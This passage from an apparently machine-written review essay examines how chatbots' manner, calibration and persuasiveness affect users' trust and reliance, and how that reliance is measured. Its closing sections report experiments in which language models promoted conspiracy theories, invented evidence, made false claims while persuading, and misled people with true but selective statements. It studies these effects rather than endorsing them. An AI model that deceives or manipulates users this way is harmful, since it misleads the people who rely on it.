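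The 57% figure does not show that people prefer an AI's advice to an expert's. No group read the same counterarguments in a leaflet or heard them from a person, so the arguments alone may explain the result. The assistant also spoke last and encouraged participants to reconsider the budget. The city was fictional, so no real person would be harmed by a flood.

### False answers and the machine heuristic

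Experiments in which a chatbot gives false answers are less reassuring. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar told 477 people they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each participant chose one question from a list and received a false answer in either a more or a less conversational style. One of the answers was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy, according to Penn State University's account of the study, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026). People found the false answers more credible when the chatbot was more conversational.

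Liao and Sundar explain this with the machine heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people judge information by their general beliefs about machines instead of examining the information itself. The shortcut can increase trust when people assume that computers are objective and accurate. The negative machine heuristic, which can reduce trust, is the belief that machines are mechanical, cannot make subjective judgments and cannot detect emotions. Someone who believes this has a reason to doubt a program's advice about her illness, because good advice seems to require judgment about her particular case.

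In their account, a conversational style keeps this doubt from coming to mind. The chatbot responds naturally to the person's exact question, so it no longer seems like the rigid machine she had in mind, and she believes it more. She has lost a reason for doubt without gaining a reason for belief, such as deciding that the chatbot is clever or kind. In this experiment, the doubt would have protected people. The evidence for this process is weaker than the evidence that a conversational style raises credibility, because the researchers randomly assigned the style but could only measure the heuristic. Something else that changed along with the heuristic may have raised credibility.

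The experiment also tested ways to make people more careful. Some participants saw a small icon warning that the information might be wrong. Others had to click a button to check the answer before continuing, others could click it if they wished, and the rest had no such tool. Trust fell only among people who clicked the button, not among those who only saw the icon. Nearly half of those who could choose whether to click did so.

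Part of this result may reflect who chose to click, since people who already doubted the answer had more reason to check it. The compulsory button is a better test because it made trusting people check too. A larger problem is that every answer in the experiment was false, so a tool that made people doubt everything would have looked as successful as one that helped them tell true answers from false ones. To show that the button improves calibration, the experiment would also need to include true answers and measure whether people still believed them after checking.

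In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan and colleagues gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot that answered three correctly and three incorrectly. One question asked which single man-eating animal had caused the most deaths. The right answer was the Champawat tigress, but in the wrong version the chatbot chose the Anopheles mosquito, which is not a single animal. Participants could look up anything they liked, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

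When the chatbot was wrong, people agreed with the warm version more often than with the neutral one, even though they could have checked the answers. The researchers think that wrong answers leave people uncertain, and that a friendly tone then makes them more likely to agree. Whether people checked depended mainly on the individual and how much they already trusted chatbots, with some checking every answer and others checking none. Participants earned ten pence for each question they answered, so they had little to gain from checking carefully. People facing a real medical decision might check more.

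### Personality and matching style

Warmth is only one part of a chatbot's manner. In *The Bots of Persuasion*, Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026) gave chatbots eight personalities by combining three contrasts: optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational. Each of 360 people talked for three minutes with one of the chatbots, which asked for donations to a fictional wildlife charity. The participants then decided how much of a virtual €10 to give.

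People trusted the pessimistic chatbots less, considered them less competent, and felt worse after talking to them. But if anything, they gave these chatbots slightly more money, though the difference was only borderline statistically significant.

This is surprising because, across all participants, each extra point of trust in the chatbot went with an extra €0.97 donated, and each extra point of perceived competence with an extra €0.92. Pessimism lowered trust by 0.22 points and perceived competence by 0.37. If trust and perceived competence had increased donations at those rates, pessimism should have cut the average gift by about €0.55. One likely reason it did not is that participants rated the chatbot after deciding what to give. Someone who has just given €8 has a motive to describe the chatbot that asked for it as trustworthy. A correlation between trust and compliance is therefore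 poor evidence that making a chatbot more trusted would increase compliance.

Another approach is to match the chatbot's style to the individual user. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, asked 240 Americans with some experience of investing to rank three pharmaceutical shares. Participants discussed their ranking with an AI, which argued for a ranking that the researchers had assigned in advance, regardless of the participant's own. They then ranked the shares again. For half of the participants, the AI matched its style to their personality, for example by writing energetically to extraverts. In a separate split, the AI related its arguments to half of the participants' circumstances, such as their income, age, household and values. The facts about the companies stayed the same throughout.

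Matching the style had no reliable effect on trust or decisions. More people changed their ranking when the style matched (53.3% against 40.8%), but the difference was not significant after correcting for testing many outcomes, and their rankings were no closer to the AI's. Relating the arguments to people's circumstances had a much clearer effect, raising the share who changed their ranking from 35.0% to 59.2% and moving their rankings towards the AI's recommendation. These participants felt more influenced but did not rate the AI as more trustworthy, intelligent or correct.

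Different kinds of tailoring may explain why this result differs from the flood experiment, where tailoring weakened a neutral assistant. An investor's age and income bear directly on how much risk she should take, whereas describing flood barriers in terms of gardening doesn't help a gardener judge whether the budget is sensible. References to a person's life may be persuasive when they give her a reason to accept the advice, and distracting otherwise. The experiments used different tasks and instructions, so this comparison is suggestive at best.

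### Why the results conflict

Some of the disagreement disappears when the results are sorted by what the researchers measured:

| Outcome | Effect of the chatbot's manner |
|---|---|
| Stated trust | No overall change with humanlike cues (Schimmelpfennig and colleagues), warmth (Yazan and colleagues, flood budget) or matched style (Rahman and colleagues); lower with pessimism (Genç and colleagues) |
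| Belief in what the chatbot says | Higher for false health claims in a conversational style (Liao and Sundar); more agreement with wrong answers from a warm chatbot (Yazan and colleagues, quiz) |
| Decision | No detectable change in points sent to the chatbot, votes on the budget, donations or share rankings |

A chatbot's manner seems to affect what people believe more easily than what they decide. Part of the reason may be that a vote for or against a budget is a coarse measure. A person whose confidence in the experts drops from 70 to 62 may still vote the same way. Decisions in these experiments also had small or imaginary consequences, so a friendly manner might still affect a real purchase.

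The chatbot's role may matter too. In the health and quiz experiments it answered questions, while in the experiments on floods, donations and shares it argued for a position. People may see friendliness as good service when it comes from an adviser, but as a sales technique when it comes from an advocate. This is only a possibility, because none of these experiments varied only the role. But it would explain why warmth helped wrong answers in one experiment by Yazan's team and weakened an argument in the other.

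Researchers also use "humanlike" for very different cues. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues include a name, typing delays and empathy, while the warmth of the assistant in the flood experiment consisted mainly of praise and emojis. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) separates a chatbot's picture, name and way of talking, so its design can show which cue matters. Designers add all of these cues to an existing model. Training a model to be warm raises a different problem, because it may also make the model's answers less accurate.

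Without a comparison group, a study can seem to show an effect that isn't real. In *From Fixed to Flexible* (Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), 60 people adjusted a chatbot's personality with sliders, and afterwards they trusted it more and found it more humanlike. No group used the same chatbot without sliders, so the rise in trust may have come from spending an hour with a capable chatbot rather than from the sliders. Yazan and colleagues describe a similar problem in research on political persuasion by Lin and colleagues. Personalisation looked like the most effective strategy in three experiments where everyone received personalised messages, but its advantage was no longer significant in a fourth that included a group without personalisation.

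Most of these experiments took place in one or two wealthy regions. The flood experiment used only British participants, the investment experiment only Americans, and the donation experiment only residents of the European Union and the United Kingdom. In the first study by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, the people who found the chatbot most humanlike lived in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil. Of these countries, their second study included only India, Egypt and Brazil.

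## How users adjust their trust, and how the adjustment is measured

Most experiments on warmth and humanlike cues lasted a single conversation, so they measured little beyond first impressions. People who use a chatbot every week see some of its answers turn out right or wrong, and they adjust their trust. Whether this brings their trust closer to the chatbot's reliability depends largely on how many of its errors they notice.

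### Learning from success and error

A user's expectations before she reads the first answer come from her general view of chatbots, the program's manner and anything she has heard about its record. Mehrotra and colleagues describe a 2008 experiment by Wang and colleagues on a combat identification aid, a device that helps soldiers tell friend from foe. Participants who knew how reliable the device was trusted it and relied on it more than those who did not.

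The user then asks a question, sees how the answer turns out, and revises her expectation. For the next question, she compares that expectation with how well she thinks she could do alone and decides whether to follow the advice.

A simple counting model shows why trust can fall quickly and recover slowly. Suppose a user expects a chatbot to be right 90% of the time, and holds this belief as firmly as if she had already seen ten answers, nine of them right. One wrong answer lowers her expectation to nine out of eleven, or 82%, and she then needs nine right answers in a row to return to 90%. If her initial belief were as firm as if she had seen a hundred answers, the same error would lower her expectation only to 89%. An error therefore lowers trust more when it comes early, before the user has seen many answers, even if she weighs the evidence sensibly.

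Real users show a similar pattern. In 1992, Lee and Moray tracked operators' trust in a simulated pasteurisation plant that sometimes developed faults. Trust fell after a fault and recovered only gradually. Some people also react more strongly than the counting model predicts. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, cites a 2015 study by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey whose title states that people "erroneously avoid algorithms after seeing them err". Avoiding an algorithm that makes mistakes is an error only if the alternative is worse. The review also lists a poor first impression among the conditions that made reliance less appropriate.

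*Trust and Calibration in AI-mediated Decision Support under Conditions of Risk*, a synthesis of studies of risky decisions, concludes that drops in reported trust do not consistently bring matching drops in reliance. This is at least partly because users compare the system's accuracy with their own. Suppose a user's estimate of a chatbot's accuracy falls from 95% to 80%. She should still follow it if she would get 60% of the answers right alone, but she should stop if she would get 85% right.

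The recovery of trust is important but little studied. The synthesis found that few studies measured reliance after a system's performance got worse, or checked over time whether people's expectations matched the system's performance. Raees and Papangelis also note that most experiments score each decision separately and don't follow how reliance develops. Researchers can't yet say with much confidence how many good answers a chatbot needs to give before a disappointed user returns to it.

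### Errors that users never notice

Operators of the pasteurisation plant got feedback because they could see the effect when a pump failed. A chatbot's wrong answer usually looks like a right one, and people often ask because they don't know the answer. If somebody asks which year a treaty came into force and gets the wrong year, nothing happens to correct her. In the bookshop, feedback is late and incomplete. The shopper finds out on the plane whether she likes the novel, but never learns whether she would have liked another one better.

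Missing feedback slows a user's learning and also biases her estimate of the system's accuracy. Suppose a chatbot gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and she notices only five of the wrong ones. She will think it was right 95 times out of 100. If she keeps missing errors at the same rate, another thousand answers will make her more confident in the 95% estimate instead of bringing it down to 80%.

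Users are likely to miss some kinds of error more than others. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier work showing that people examine an AI's reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion. They may therefore count a wrong answer as another success if it matches what they already believe. Mehrotra and colleagues describe a similar, older concern from Knee and Schryver, who suggested that when a machine reliably performs tasks its operators do not fully understand, the operators may come to accept its actions without question.

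### The calibration gap

Users could adjust their trust without feedback if a chatbot's answers showed how likely they were to be right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested whether they do by comparing two kinds of confidence in the same answers. Model confidence was the probability that a language model internally assigned to its answer. For a multiple-choice question, this was the probability of the option it chose, relative to the other options. For a trivia question, the researchers showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and recorded the probability of "true". Human confidence was a participant's estimate of the chance that the answer was right, made after reading the model's explanation.

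The 301 participants, all in the United States, each judged 40 answers. The answers came from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, all old models by late 2026. Participants never saw the probability that the model assigned to its answer being right. In an example illustrating the method, that probability is 46%, but a reader of the model's explanation estimates it at 95%.

Steyvers and colleagues measured the calibration error and discrimination of these estimates. Calibration error is the gap between confidence and accuracy. To compute it, a researcher groups answers by the confidence people gave them, finds the gap within each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. If participants rate ten answers as about 90% likely to be right and six are right, the gap for that group is about 30 percentage points. Discrimination is the ability to tell right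 answers from wrong ones. The researchers scored it as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1.

If a model is right half the time, a user who gives every answer a 50% chance of being correct has a calibration error of zero but cannot tell which answers to follow.

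Participants did badly on both calibration and discrimination. Their calibration error was much larger than the models' own, and on the multiple-choice questions this was mainly because they overestimated the models' accuracy. Their discrimination scores were between 0.59 and 0.60 for all three models, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' internal confidence. That confidence was therefore a fairly useful guide to which answers were doubtful, but hardly any of this information reached participants.

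The researchers' choice of questions probably made overconfidence look worse than it is in ordinary use. They picked questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, and the models answered only 50% to 63% of them correctly. Participants used to a more accurate chatbot could not have known how hard these questions were. The selection explains less about discrimination, because that score depends on whether people rate right answers above wrong ones, not on how optimistic they are overall.

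Steyvers and colleagues also varied the wording and length of the explanations. People's confidence rose as the opening changed from "I am not sure" to "I am somewhat sure" and "I am sure". It was also higher with long explanations than with short ones, and lowest when people saw only the answer and a statement of certainty. For GPT-3.5, a typical long explanation had 115 words and a short one 34. The extra words did not help people judge the answers. Discrimination was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the researchers' analysis found evidence of no real effect.

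The length of an explanation is not a reliable guide to whether an answer is right, because a language model can write a fluent paragraph supporting a wrong answer as easily as a right one. According to *Adjust for Trust* (2025), earlier research found that readers tend to believe long written explanations that seem plausible without checking their accuracy or logic. This fits the experiment by Liao and Sundar, in which people found false health claims more credible when the chatbot was more conversational.

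When participants answered the multiple-choice questions themselves, with the model's help, they chose its answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right in 33% of cases and the model was right in 39%. People without specialist knowledge can rarely answer these questions, so following the model was often the best participants could do. Their choices are therefore weak evidence of whether they could spot an error in a subject they know.

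Asking a chatbot how sure it is may not help users decide how far to trust it, because its stated confidence can differ from what its internal activity indicates about its accuracy. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) describes tests in which researchers asked models only for answers, then trained a simple statistical tool to predict from the models' internal activity how often they would get each question right. The predictions were well calibrated, but the internal pattern that tracked accuracy was almost unrelated to the pattern behind the confidence the models expressed in words.

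### Trust that fits one model and not another

Users who learn one chatbot's habits face another difficulty when they switch to a different one. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark from the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis, tests models on difficult factual questions that they may decline to answer. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that were not fully correct, including partial answers and refusals. This measures how often a model guesses wrongly when it could have admitted that it did not know.

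The rates differ widely between models. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reports 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

A user needs a slightly different number, the percentage of the model's attempted answers that are right. The published scores allow an estimate. The benchmark's net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so any two of the published figures give the rest. The results below leave out partial answers and are approximate because the published scores are rounded.

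| Model and effort setting | Right answers, out of 100 questions | Wrong answers, out of 100 questions | Share of answers given that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48 | 2 | 96% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58 | 5 | 93% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79 | 12 | 87% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 65 | 17 | 79% |

Users who switch models can keep a level of trust that was well-founded for the old model but doesn't fit the new one. Someone who has used Gemini 4 Argon for months could reasonably have learned to expect about four wrong answers in every hundred it gives. If she switches to Claude Opus 5.5 with the same expectation, about 21 in every hundred will be wrong. A user who switches the other way and remains as doubtful as before will reject many correct answers.

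A model that guesses less is not necessarily better overall. Claude Fable 5.2 gave the most correct answers of the four, although it guessed wrongly on more than half of the questions it did not get right. Gemini 4 Argon left about half of the questions without a full answer, which some users would find more annoying than an occasional error. The questions are hard by design, and Artificial Analysis removed the ones that had become too easy, so all four models should make fewer errors on everyday questions.

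The rate can also change under the same model name. Gemini 4 Carbon guessed wrongly 11% of the time at high effort but 4% at medium effort, and a customer of a business that deploys the model may not know which setting the business uses. New versions also make users' experience out of date. Less than three weeks after the October figures, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported on GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor to GPT-6 Astra.

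### Scoring reliance

To find out whether people follow advice when they should, researchers need to know what they would have done without it. A study that counts only final answers cannot separate a user whom the advice convinced from one who already had the same answer. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore had people answer first, see the AI's advice, and then answer again. They ignored cases where the first answer matched the advice, and split the rest into two scores:

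- Relative AI reliance is the number of times a user switched from a wrong answer to correct advice, divided by the number of times she was wrong at first and the advice was correct.
- Relative self-reliance is the number of times she kept a right answer against wrong advice, divided by the number of times she was right at first and the advice was wrong.

Both scores run from 0 to 1. A low score on relative AI reliance means underreliance, and a low score on relative self-reliance means overreliance.

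Suppose a user and an AI answer 100 questions. Both are right on 50 and both are wrong on 10. On another 30, only the AI is right, and the user switches to its answer on 21 of them, so her relative AI reliance is 21 ÷ 30 = 0.70. On the last 10, only the user is right, and she keeps her answer on 4 of them, so her relative self-reliance is 4 ÷ 10 = 0.40. If her score on the other 60 questions doesn't change, her final score is 50 + 21 + 4 = 75.

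She would have scored 60 alone, so the advice helped her. But the AI alone would have scored 80, and a user who always knew whether to believe herself or the AI would have scored 90. The pair did worse than the AI because she rejected nine of its correct answers and corrected only four of its wrong ones. According to Schemmer and colleagues, a person improves on an AI's performance only if she corrects more wrong answers than she rejects correct ones.

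The condition is hard to meet when the AI is much better than the user. With relative self-reliance at 0.40, she would have to accept 27 of the AI's 30 correct answers for the pair to beat the AI by one point. If she still accepted only 21, she would have to reject all ten wrong answers.

She was not necessarily careless. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which have a pattern that people can learn, from random ones, which do not. If the AI's errors in the example were random and she had no other way to recognise them, she would do best to follow it every time. She would then score 80, although her relative self-reliance would be zero. The benchmark of 90 may be impossible for a real person to reach. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) proposes a fairer benchmark, the best result anyone could achieve by combining the information in the user's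 own prediction and the AI's recommendation.

Schemmer and colleagues tested their scores on 200 people who had to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The AI was normally right 86% of the time, but the researchers chose 16 reviews on which it was right half the time. In the group that saw only the AI's verdict, relative AI reliance was 0.30 and relative self-reliance was 0.72. These people mostly kept their own answers, and their accuracy did not improve: it was 55.5% before the advice and 53.9% after it.

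Some of this stubbornness may come from the method. People may be reluctant to abandon an answer once they have committed to it, and Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that the two-step procedure could have lowered relative AI reliance. Chatbot users rarely write down their own answer before they ask, so the scores may underestimate how readily people follow a chatbot in ordinary life.

### Three views of the same behaviour

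A review by Raees and Papangelis found 22 studies, published from 2020 to 2025, that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour. Ten took what the review calls the traditional view and considered only whether the advice and the final decision were right. Another ten used the appropriateness view of Schemmer and colleagues. The remaining two used the dominance view of Cabitza and colleagues, which is used mainly in high-stakes fields, and assessed whether the technology's influence made the decision better or worse.

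Applied to the example, the three views classify the user's decisions like this:

| What happened | Questions | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right, answer kept | 50 | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |
| Both wrong, answer kept | 10 | Overreliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Only AI right, user switched | 21 | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial overreliance |
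| Only AI right, user held firm | 9 | Underreliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Only user right, she held firm | 4 | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Only user right, she switched | 6 | Overreliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental overreliance |

The choice of view changes the results a great deal. In the traditional view, the user's overreliance rate is 80%, because she ended up with the wrong answer in 16 of the 20 cases where the advice was wrong. In the appropriateness view, it is six out of ten, or 60%. The review's appendix gives another formula, which divides those six cases by all 40 initial disagreements to get 15%. A reader who compares overreliance rates from different experiments without checking the formula could easily mistake the effect of the formula for a difference in how users behaved.

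The appropriateness view is the most informative of the three for studying influence because it counts only cases where the advice could have changed the answer. The traditional view attributes to the AI even errors that the user would have made anyway. The dominance view includes all cases and separates good influence from bad, but its labels are confusing. It uses the term "beneficial overreliance" for cases where a user rightly accepts a correction, which is not overreliance in the ordinary sense.

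Leaving out the cases of agreement is also a problem because a user may stop looking for the right answer when a chatbot endorses her mistake, and the appropriateness view does not count this. The omission matters more for chatbots that tend to agree with people.

An overall score can also rise without any improvement in judgment. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that adding explanations to AI advice raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people corrected wrong advice about equally often with explanations (37.7% of cases) and without them (40.0%). The researchers warn that the gain is not evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong. Such a gain can arise when people follow all advice more often. If 80 of 100 pieces of advice are right, and people become five percentage points more likely to follow any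 advice, they gain four right decisions and lose one.

All three views depend on there being a right answer. Raees and Papangelis point out that the output of generative AI often has none. In the bookshop, for example, no single novel is the correct one for a long flight. Measuring how much the shopper enjoys the book would still require somebody to decide whose goals count, since the shop may prefer the title that earns it more. Schemmer and colleagues observe that when an adviser's goals differ from the user's, its designers often have no interest in helping the user question its advice.

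### The dispute over trust questionnaires

Many researchers still measure trust by asking people about it. Raees and Papangelis object that ratings of trust and confidence measure how users perceive a system, not whether they rely on it appropriately. Even so, 20 of the 22 studies in their review collected some kind of rating along with behaviour.

In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who rated their own reliance on an AI higher were more likely to follow its recommendations. The correlation was 0.425, which is moderate by the standards of psychology. The ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in this behaviour, but only about 7% of the variation in how often people used the AI's explanations. People who made more use of the underlying evidence tended to report less reliance on the AI.

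Part of the mismatch comes from using a general question about trust to predict a specific decision. A user may honestly rate a chatbot as trustworthy and still reject its advice on a subject she knows well. Self-confidence also affects the decision. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) summarises research in which people who were surer of their first answer relied more on themselves, particularly when that answer was correct. Others follow advice despite their reservations, as *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* notes, and a low trust rating would not have predicted their choice.

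Some of the unexplained 82% of the variance is probably noise. A person who makes only about a dozen decisions in an experiment may follow the AI more or less often than usual because of the questions she happens to get. This would lower the measured correlation even if the ratings were perfect, so the true correlation may be higher than 0.425.

Even if trust questionnaires predicted reliance more closely, they would not measure whether that reliance was appropriate. Schemmer and colleagues asked participants how far they agreed with statements such as "I think I can trust the AI". Participants who reported more trust accepted more of the right advice (higher relative AI reliance) and more of the wrong advice (lower relative self-reliance). Both effects were statistically significant but very small, at 0.06 and 0.05 of a standard deviation. Participants filled in the questionnaire after the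 task, so their decisions may have influenced their ratings.

In the same experiment, a questionnaire alone could have missed a possible difference in how much users relied on the AI. A second group saw the AI's verdict with the words that had influenced it highlighted. Their relative AI reliance was 0.39, compared with 0.30 in the other group, a borderline statistically significant difference. Their average trust rating was almost the same as the other group's, at 4.40 out of 7 compared with 4.45.

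Behavioural scores also have limits, because they do not show why somebody followed the advice. A few questions about trust could distinguish a shopper who was merely in a hurry from one who is likely to ask the chatbot again.

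## How conversational systems change people's minds

Researchers can score appropriate reliance only on questions that have a right answer. People also talk to chatbots about questions without one, such as whether the government should raise the minimum wage, and the conversation may change what they think. Researchers usually measure this by asking people to rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. They then compare these people with others whom nobody tried to persuade.

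The elaboration likelihood model, which the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo set out in 1986, describes two routes by which a message can change someone's mind. On the central route, a person thinks about the arguments, which the model calls "elaboration", and accepts them if they seem good. On the peripheral route, she relies on surface signs, such as whether the source sounds expert or how many arguments it offers. People elaborate more when the subject matters to them and they have the time and knowledge to follow the argument, and the opinions they form this way tend to last longer. If a bookshop's chatbot gives a shopper twelve reasons to buy a novel, she may compare each one with her own taste, or she may assume that a book with twelve reasons to buy it must be good.

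The experiments on donations and flood budgets did not find that warm, humanlike chatbots were clearly more persuasive, so chatbots probably don't persuade mainly through surface signs such as names, praise and emojis. Larger experiments suggest that what a chatbot says matters more, although it is less clear how carefully people examine it.

### Many claims, some of them false

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and the model argued for a position the researchers had chosen. Talking to a model changed people's opinions 41% to 52% more than reading a 200-word message written by the same model.

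The researchers randomly gave the models one of eight instructions. Some used strategies from psychological theories of persuasion, such as telling stories or appealing to the listener's moral values. One told the model to focus on facts and evidence, and another, the basic instruction, only told it to be as persuasive as it could. The instruction to use facts worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic instruction. Moral appeals did worse than the basic instruction.

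Hackenburg and colleagues also counted the checkable factual claims in each conversation. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. This is weaker evidence than the comparison between instructions, because the researchers did not randomly assign the number of claims, and conversations with more claims may also be longer or sound more confident.

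Personalisation added only 0.4 points on average, even when the researchers trained models on data about participants' demographics and politics. Unlike the personal circumstances in the investment experiment, a voter's age often has little to do with the question under discussion.

A model's size mattered less than how its developer had trained it to behave. Training a model with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points, while two versions of GPT-4o of the same size differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained them differently after the initial stage.

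Accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. Overall, 81% of the models' claims were mostly accurate. For the more persuasive version of GPT-4o, the figure was 62% when the researchers told it to use facts and 78% with other instructions. A model that has to produce many supporting facts may run out of true ones. The false claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive.

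However, telling a model to use facts does not always make it more persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments with 19,145 people in which the same instruction made Claude and Grok models more persuasive but GPT models much less persuasive. For GPT-4.1, it cut the rise in support for the model's position from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points. Newer models may already supply plenty of facts without being told to, but Chen and colleagues did not establish this.

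Conversations with the models also persuaded people more than a real campaign video did on whether illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. The conversations raised support by 20.3 percentage points on average, compared with 13.5 for the video. But the video lasted a minute at most, while a typical conversation had seven turns, so part of the difference may come from the time people spent on the subject.

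### Contests with human experts

Comparing a chatbot with a person who also converses avoids this problem. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, made this comparison in four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants. Participants exchanged messages with either an AI or a human persuader, without being told which. Some of the human persuaders were ordinary online workers. The others competed for prizes of up to £1,000, and the debaters among them also chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation.

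| Human persuaders | Change in opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Hackenburg and colleagues then coached 43 of the debaters for eight hours. The debaters could practise against the AI, read its instructions, and see what it would have said at any point in their own earlier conversations. Afterwards they made about 50% more claims than before. Their persuasiveness rose by only one point, which could be due to chance, and the AI was still 4.1 points more persuasive.

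In the same experiment, the researchers limited some of the AIs to roughly the length and speed of a human debater. A debater typically took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the unrestricted AI produced 294 words almost instantly. The restricted AI wrote about 55 words per message in 92 seconds, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of zero, give or take 1.7 points. Better rhetoric or a better understanding of people should have given the AI an advantage at human speed too, so this is good evidence that its advantage comes from the amount it can write. Because the researchers limited length and speed together, the test cannot show which matters more. It also doesn't show whether the result applies to speech, where even an AI has to talk at a pace people can follow.

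The slower AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Participants thought its arguments were weaker and felt they had learned less, but they rated it as more humanlike. It was also less persuasive, which is the opposite of what one would expect if its influence came from humanlike manners.

The researchers divided participants by 14 characteristics into 49 overlapping subgroups. The AI's lead over human persuaders was statistically significant in 45 of them, where it ranged from 3.3 to 9.0 points. It was larger among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points against 5.4) and among those who had been less favourable to the position (8.7 against 3.7), although people who already agree have less room to move. These figures don't show which people are easiest to persuade, because someone whom both an AI and a human debater can easily sway adds nothing to the AI's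 lead.

The fourth experiment measured donations. Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence, more than three times the canvassers' 6.6 pence. A pound is a small sum, and professional fundraisers may do better when people can see or hear them. The platform also blocked copying and pasting, so no one could use the prepared replies that a real campaign would probably give its staff.

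### Promoting conspiracy theories

A conversational system that persuades mainly by supplying claims could be just as effective at arguing for false conclusions as for true ones. Early research looked at beneficial uses. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) found that conversations with GPT-4 Turbo reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20% among 2,190 believers.

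In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could raise or lower belief in conspiracy theories among 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers told a model to argue for or against it. In the first of four experiments, a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The difference in size between these effects could be due to chance. Standard GPT-4o produced similar results.

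In the third experiment, the researchers told the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Under this instruction, promoting a theory raised belief by only 4.6 points, while arguing against one still lowered it by 11.0. Promotion was less effective partly because the model did not promote the theory in about 15% of conversations. In many of these, it started presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. The model was also less persuasive when it did promote the theory as instructed.

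Some effect remained because it is possible to mislead people with true statements, which is called paltering. For example, a chatbot could truthfully say that governments have carried out secret experiments on their citizens and let the listener connect this with the trails behind aircraft. Someone who checked each statement would find nothing wrong. Requiring every claim to be accurate therefore helps a great deal but does not guarantee that the listener will reach an accurate conclusion.

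Developers' choices also affect how a model changes people's beliefs. In the fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues allowed newer models to invent evidence. When told to promote a theory, Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro raised belief in it by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly refused or argued against the theory, so belief fell by 14 points.

Corrections worked well. In the first experiment, participants who had heard the case for a theory learned that the AI had misled them, and another AI conversation rebutted the false claims. Their belief fell to about six points below where it had started. However, the correction came immediately, and few people misled by a chatbot at home will get one. The experiments also covered only undecided people, so they don't show whether an AI could convince a firm sceptic.

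### Why people argue back less

*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking to another participant and others to an AI. In both cases, a language model wrote the replies and argued against the person's initial view. People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were persuaded more.

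Tomaino attributes this to people's belief that an AI cannot change its mind. Many participants said that an AI has no real opinions or that its position is fixed in advance, so they saw little point in arguing. People who don't argue back are easier to persuade because they don't have to think of reasons for their own views.

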